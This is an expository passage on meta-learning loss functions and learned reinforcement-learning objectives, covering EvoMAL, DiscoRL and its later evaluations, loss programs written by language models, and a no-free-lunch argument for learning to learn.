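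Even advice about how to test learning algorithms depends on the domain. *A Study of Cross-Validation and Bootstrap for Accuracy Estimation and Model Selection* reports over half a million runs of C4.5 and Naive Bayes. It recommends ten-fold cross-validation with a similar mix of classes in each fold, but only for real data sets similar to those in the study.

Designers can also use experience from earlier problems. *Improving Cross-validation Based Classifier Selection using Meta-Learning* (2013) describes a program that learns to choose among classifiers using their cross-validation errors and other measures of the data. In some simulated situations, it chose better than cross-validation alone.

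### How a loss can be learned

A program can use earlier problems to construct a new loss instead of choosing one from a list. Raymond (2025), in *Meta-Learning Loss Functions for Deep Neural Networks*, argues that the usual losses are a small fraction of the possible ones. People designed them for broad classes of tasks, and this generality is a disadvantage because a user normally cares about one task. Raymond aims to learn a loss that suits a particular task or family of tasks.

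The method has two nested loops:

1. The inner loop trains a model on one problem's training data, using the current version of the loss.
2. The program scores the trained model on validation data from the same problem, using a fixed evaluation measure.
3. The outer loop changes the loss to improve this score, usually averaged over many problems, and the process repeats.
4. At the end, the designer typically freezes the loss and uses it to train new models on new problems.

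If φ stands for the adjustable numbers in the loss, w_t(φ) for the weights that the inner loop reaches on problem t, and V_t for the validation error, the outer loop looks for the φ that minimises

Σ_t V_t(w_t(φ)).

In the earlier example with five measurements, adding a penalty kc² to the sum of squared errors made the best guess 20/(5 + k). Here k corresponds to φ and the guess to the trained weights. Suppose the only validation measurement is 3 and the evaluation measure is squared error. When k is 0, the guess is 4 and the validation error is 1. Increasing k changes the guess at the rate −20/(5 + k)², which is −0.8 at k = 0, so the validation error changes at the rate 2 × (4 − 3) × (−0.8) = −1.6. The outer loop therefore raises k until it reaches 5/3, where the guess is 3.

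This rate of change is called a meta-gradient. The same calculation works when φ contains thousands of numbers, although the program then has to trace the effect of each one through many steps of training. Another approach is to evolve losses by repeatedly altering the best candidates and keeping the changes that work.

Raymond's first system, EvoMAL, learns losses as formulas that people can read. Patterns in these formulas led Raymond to a faster version of label smoothing, which trains a classifier towards slightly less than full confidence. A second system, AdaLFL, lets the loss change while the model is training.

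The outer loop cannot set its own evaluation measure, because it could then make every answer count as perfect. *Subjective functions* (2025) notes that methods for learning losses typically prevent this by tying the outer loop to some objective measure of task performance. A person must still decide what counts as success.

### A learned rule for reinforcement learning

The best-known learned objective is DiscoRL, which Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) published in *Nature*. It grew out of *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020), in which an update rule learned from simple tasks such as grid worlds transferred to Atari video games.

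In DiscoRL, a neural network called the meta-network replaces a hand-written loss. It receives an agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and outputs targets for the agent's next update. The meta-network starts with random weights. Many agents learn from it in different games, and an outer loop adjusts it with meta-gradients to increase their reward. Some of the agents' predictions have no meaning fixed in advance, so the outer loop can find uses for them.

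The researchers learned one version, Disco57, from 57 Atari games. They tested it on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and on DMLab-30, a set of tasks in three-dimensional worlds. They then added these two sets to the training games to learn Disco103, and tested both versions on the games Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. Across these benchmarks, DiscoRL beat the best existing methods or was competitive with them. Learning the rule from more games, and more varied ones, also improved it.

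These results are good evidence that a learned objective can work outside the games it was learned from. But the tests still used video games, and later studies tested Disco103 under conditions less like the original ones.

*GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) compared it with DQN, a standard hand-designed algorithm, using small networks and 4 million steps of experience per agent. Gaspard also learned a new rule from 16 artificial games in which random neural networks determined what happened and which actions earned rewards. The table gives average scores over five agents, and higher is better.

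| Task | Gaspard's rule before learning | Gaspard's rule after learning | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −498.7 | −227.1 | −97.2 | **−82.5** |
| LunarLander | −184.6 | 47.4 | 93.7 | **188.2** |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | **9.2** |
| Space Invaders | 150.0 | 178.1 | 219.8 | **297.1** |
| Qbert | 160.8 | 281.9 | **873.6** | 409.0 |
| Seaquest | 74.9 | 189.5 | **440.5** | 388.5 |

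Acrobot and LunarLander are the only tasks here that weren't among Disco103's training games, and DQN did better on both. But DQN also did much better on Breakout, which was a training game. Gaspard's agents took the Atari console's memory as input instead of the screen, and had much less experience than the agents used to learn Disco103. The changes in network, input and training length may therefore explain as much of Disco103's weakness as the change of task.

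Gaspard's learned rule improved on its random starting point everywhere it was tested, but most on games like those it had learned from. On four new artificial games from the same generator as its training games, it closed an average of 96% of the gap between random play and DQN. On the six tasks in the table, it closed between 19% and 65% of the gap between the untrained rule and DQN.

*From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) used Disco103, which was learned from agents acting alone, to train agents that have to cooperate. In Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen, these agents scored 9.96 with unfamiliar partners. Agents trained with MAPPO, a hand-designed algorithm for teams, scored 2.99 with unfamiliar partners and 18.49 with the partners they had trained with. Disco103 therefore did better than MAPPO with unfamiliar partners, far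 outside its original domain, but training had made both kinds of agent worse with such partners. MAPPO's score had fallen by 9.81 points, and the reported difference between the methods implies a fall of about 3.4 points for Disco103.

Which algorithm did better also depended on the amount of training. On a navigation task, MAPPO was ahead after about 131,000 steps, but Disco103 was ahead after about a million.

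Earlier learned objectives also had mixed results. MetaGenRL, described in *Improving Generalization in Meta Reinforcement Learning using Learned Objectives* (2019), was only marginally better than two hand-designed algorithms on a lunar-landing task when it had learned from similar tasks, and was worse than them when it had learned from different ones.

### Letting language models write the objective

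A language model can also propose new losses as code. Li, Ge and colleagues (*RLDISCOVER*, 2026) used one to rewrite parts of three reinforcement-learning algorithms, SAC, PPO and DQN. They ran a separate search for each of 26 combinations of task and algorithm, and every search found a program that scored higher than the original algorithm.

Most of the winning programs (16 of 17 for SAC, 5 of 5 for PPO and 3 of 4 for DQN) replaced squared error with a robust loss, which grows more slowly for large errors. Value functions learn partly from their own inaccurate predictions, so their targets are noisy, and a robust loss limits the effect of the worst targets. This suggests that robust losses suit much of reinforcement learning. However, the searches were less independent than they look, because the same kind of language model proposed the changes, and its training data probably included material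 on robust losses. The winning programs also contained other changes, so their scores do not isolate the effect of the loss.

Two details make the gains look less general. On nine movement tasks, the median gain was 20.1% when the search started from the researchers' own version of SAC, but only 2.6% when it started from stronger public code. The researchers also chose the best of up to five finalists as each winner, and they seem to report the same scores they used to choose it, which would tend to overstate its performance.

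The tests on other tasks avoid this second problem. Li and colleagues tested each of four winning programs on eight tasks that had not been used in the search for it. Three beat the original algorithm on six or seven of the eight, but the fourth did so on only two. The fourth changed its behaviour after fixed numbers of training steps, which had suited its original task. A more successful program used the fraction of training completed instead, so its schedule adjusted to the length of each run.

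*Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for this kind of transfer. A language model writes a loss or another part of a learning algorithm while experimenting on some data sets, and the result is scored on data sets not used in those experiments. For example, the model might develop an image classification loss using ImageNet and CIFAR-10, which would then be tested on CIFAR-100.

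Goldie and colleagues tried three language models from 2025 and rated the results with Elo, the system used for chess players. By these ratings, standard code would beat the best model's code in about 64% of comparisons on the data sets used for development, and in about 70% on the hidden ones. They see signs of overfitting to the development data, although one of the other models slightly narrowed its gap on the hidden data. In another experiment, they adjusted a model's instructions using between one and 30 tasks. Using more tasks improved its rating on hidden data, even in areas of machine learning that none of those tasks covered. The improvement in those areas was small, from 983 to 1024, with overlapping margins of error.

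### No free lunch for learning to learn

All these methods use solved problems to prepare for new ones. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that this cannot help if every sequence of problems is equally likely.

Suppose there are N problems, each with n inputs and k possible labels, so that each problem's target is one of kⁿ functions. Someone has solved the first m problems and knows their targets completely. Then k^((N−m)n) sequences of targets are still possible, and each of the kⁿ functions comes next in exactly k^((N−m−1)n) of them. The proof turns the whole sequence into a single learning problem:

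1. Give each of the kⁿ possible targets its own code number.
2. A sequence of problems is now a function. Its input is a problem's position in the sequence, and its label is the code number of that problem's target.
3. The m solved problems are training examples for this function, and the next problem is an unseen input.
4. The ordinary no-free-lunch count therefore applies, with N inputs and kⁿ labels. Every label for the unseen input appears in equally many of the remaining functions.

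In the three-input example, four problems can form 8⁴ = 4,096 sequences. Solving the first three leaves eight possible sequences, one for each possible fourth target. The changes penalty and the ones penalty are each right for only four of these eight targets, even if the changes penalty gave the right answer on all three solved problems.

The result covers every outer loop, because an outer loop only uses solved problems to produce a cost function for the next one, and by the original theorem all cost functions perform equally well there. An outer loop that kept the loss with the highest validation error would therefore do as well as one that kept the loss with the lowest.

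Solved problems become useful when some sequences are more likely than others. Suppose all the problems come from the same domain, which is equally likely to be either of two from the earlier example. In one, each label is 1 with probability 0.1, and in the other, neighbouring labels match with probability 0.8.

| Choice of penalty | Error if ones are rare | Error if neighbours match | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
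| Always the ones penalty | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Always the changes penalty | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| The better one for the domain | 0.10 | 0.20 | **0.15** |

A designer with no experience should use the changes penalty. Solved problems can then reveal the domain. For instance, a target of 111 has a probability of 0.001 if ones are rare and 0.32 if neighbours match, so seeing it once multiplies the odds of the second domain over the first by 320. With enough solved problems, the designer can almost always choose the better penalty and bring the average error close to 0.15. But if each problem came from a newly chosen domain, earlier problems would not help, and the designer should always use the changes penalty.

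### Using past tasks to choose an objective

Evidence about a domain can therefore guide the choice of objective if future tasks resemble past ones in the ways that affect the choice, even if their answers differ. For example, a loss learned from noisy temperature measurements may work for pressure measurements if large errors are about equally common in both. The same loss may fail on new temperature data if a better thermometer has changed the noise.

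Learned starting weights for networks have the same limitation as learned losses. According to *Acquiring and Adapting Priors for Novel Tasks via Neural Meta-Architectures* (2025), the features behind these weights stop generalising when the distribution of test tasks changes.

The best test of a loss is to hold out whole families of tasks, as Oh and colleagues did with Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. Holding out individual examples only shows whether the loss works on more data from the same tasks. Where tasks change over time, the held-out ones should also be the most recent. For example, the designer of a spam filter could choose a loss using emails from one year and check it on emails from the next. If spammers later change their methods, the designer may have to choose the loss again as well as retrain the filter.
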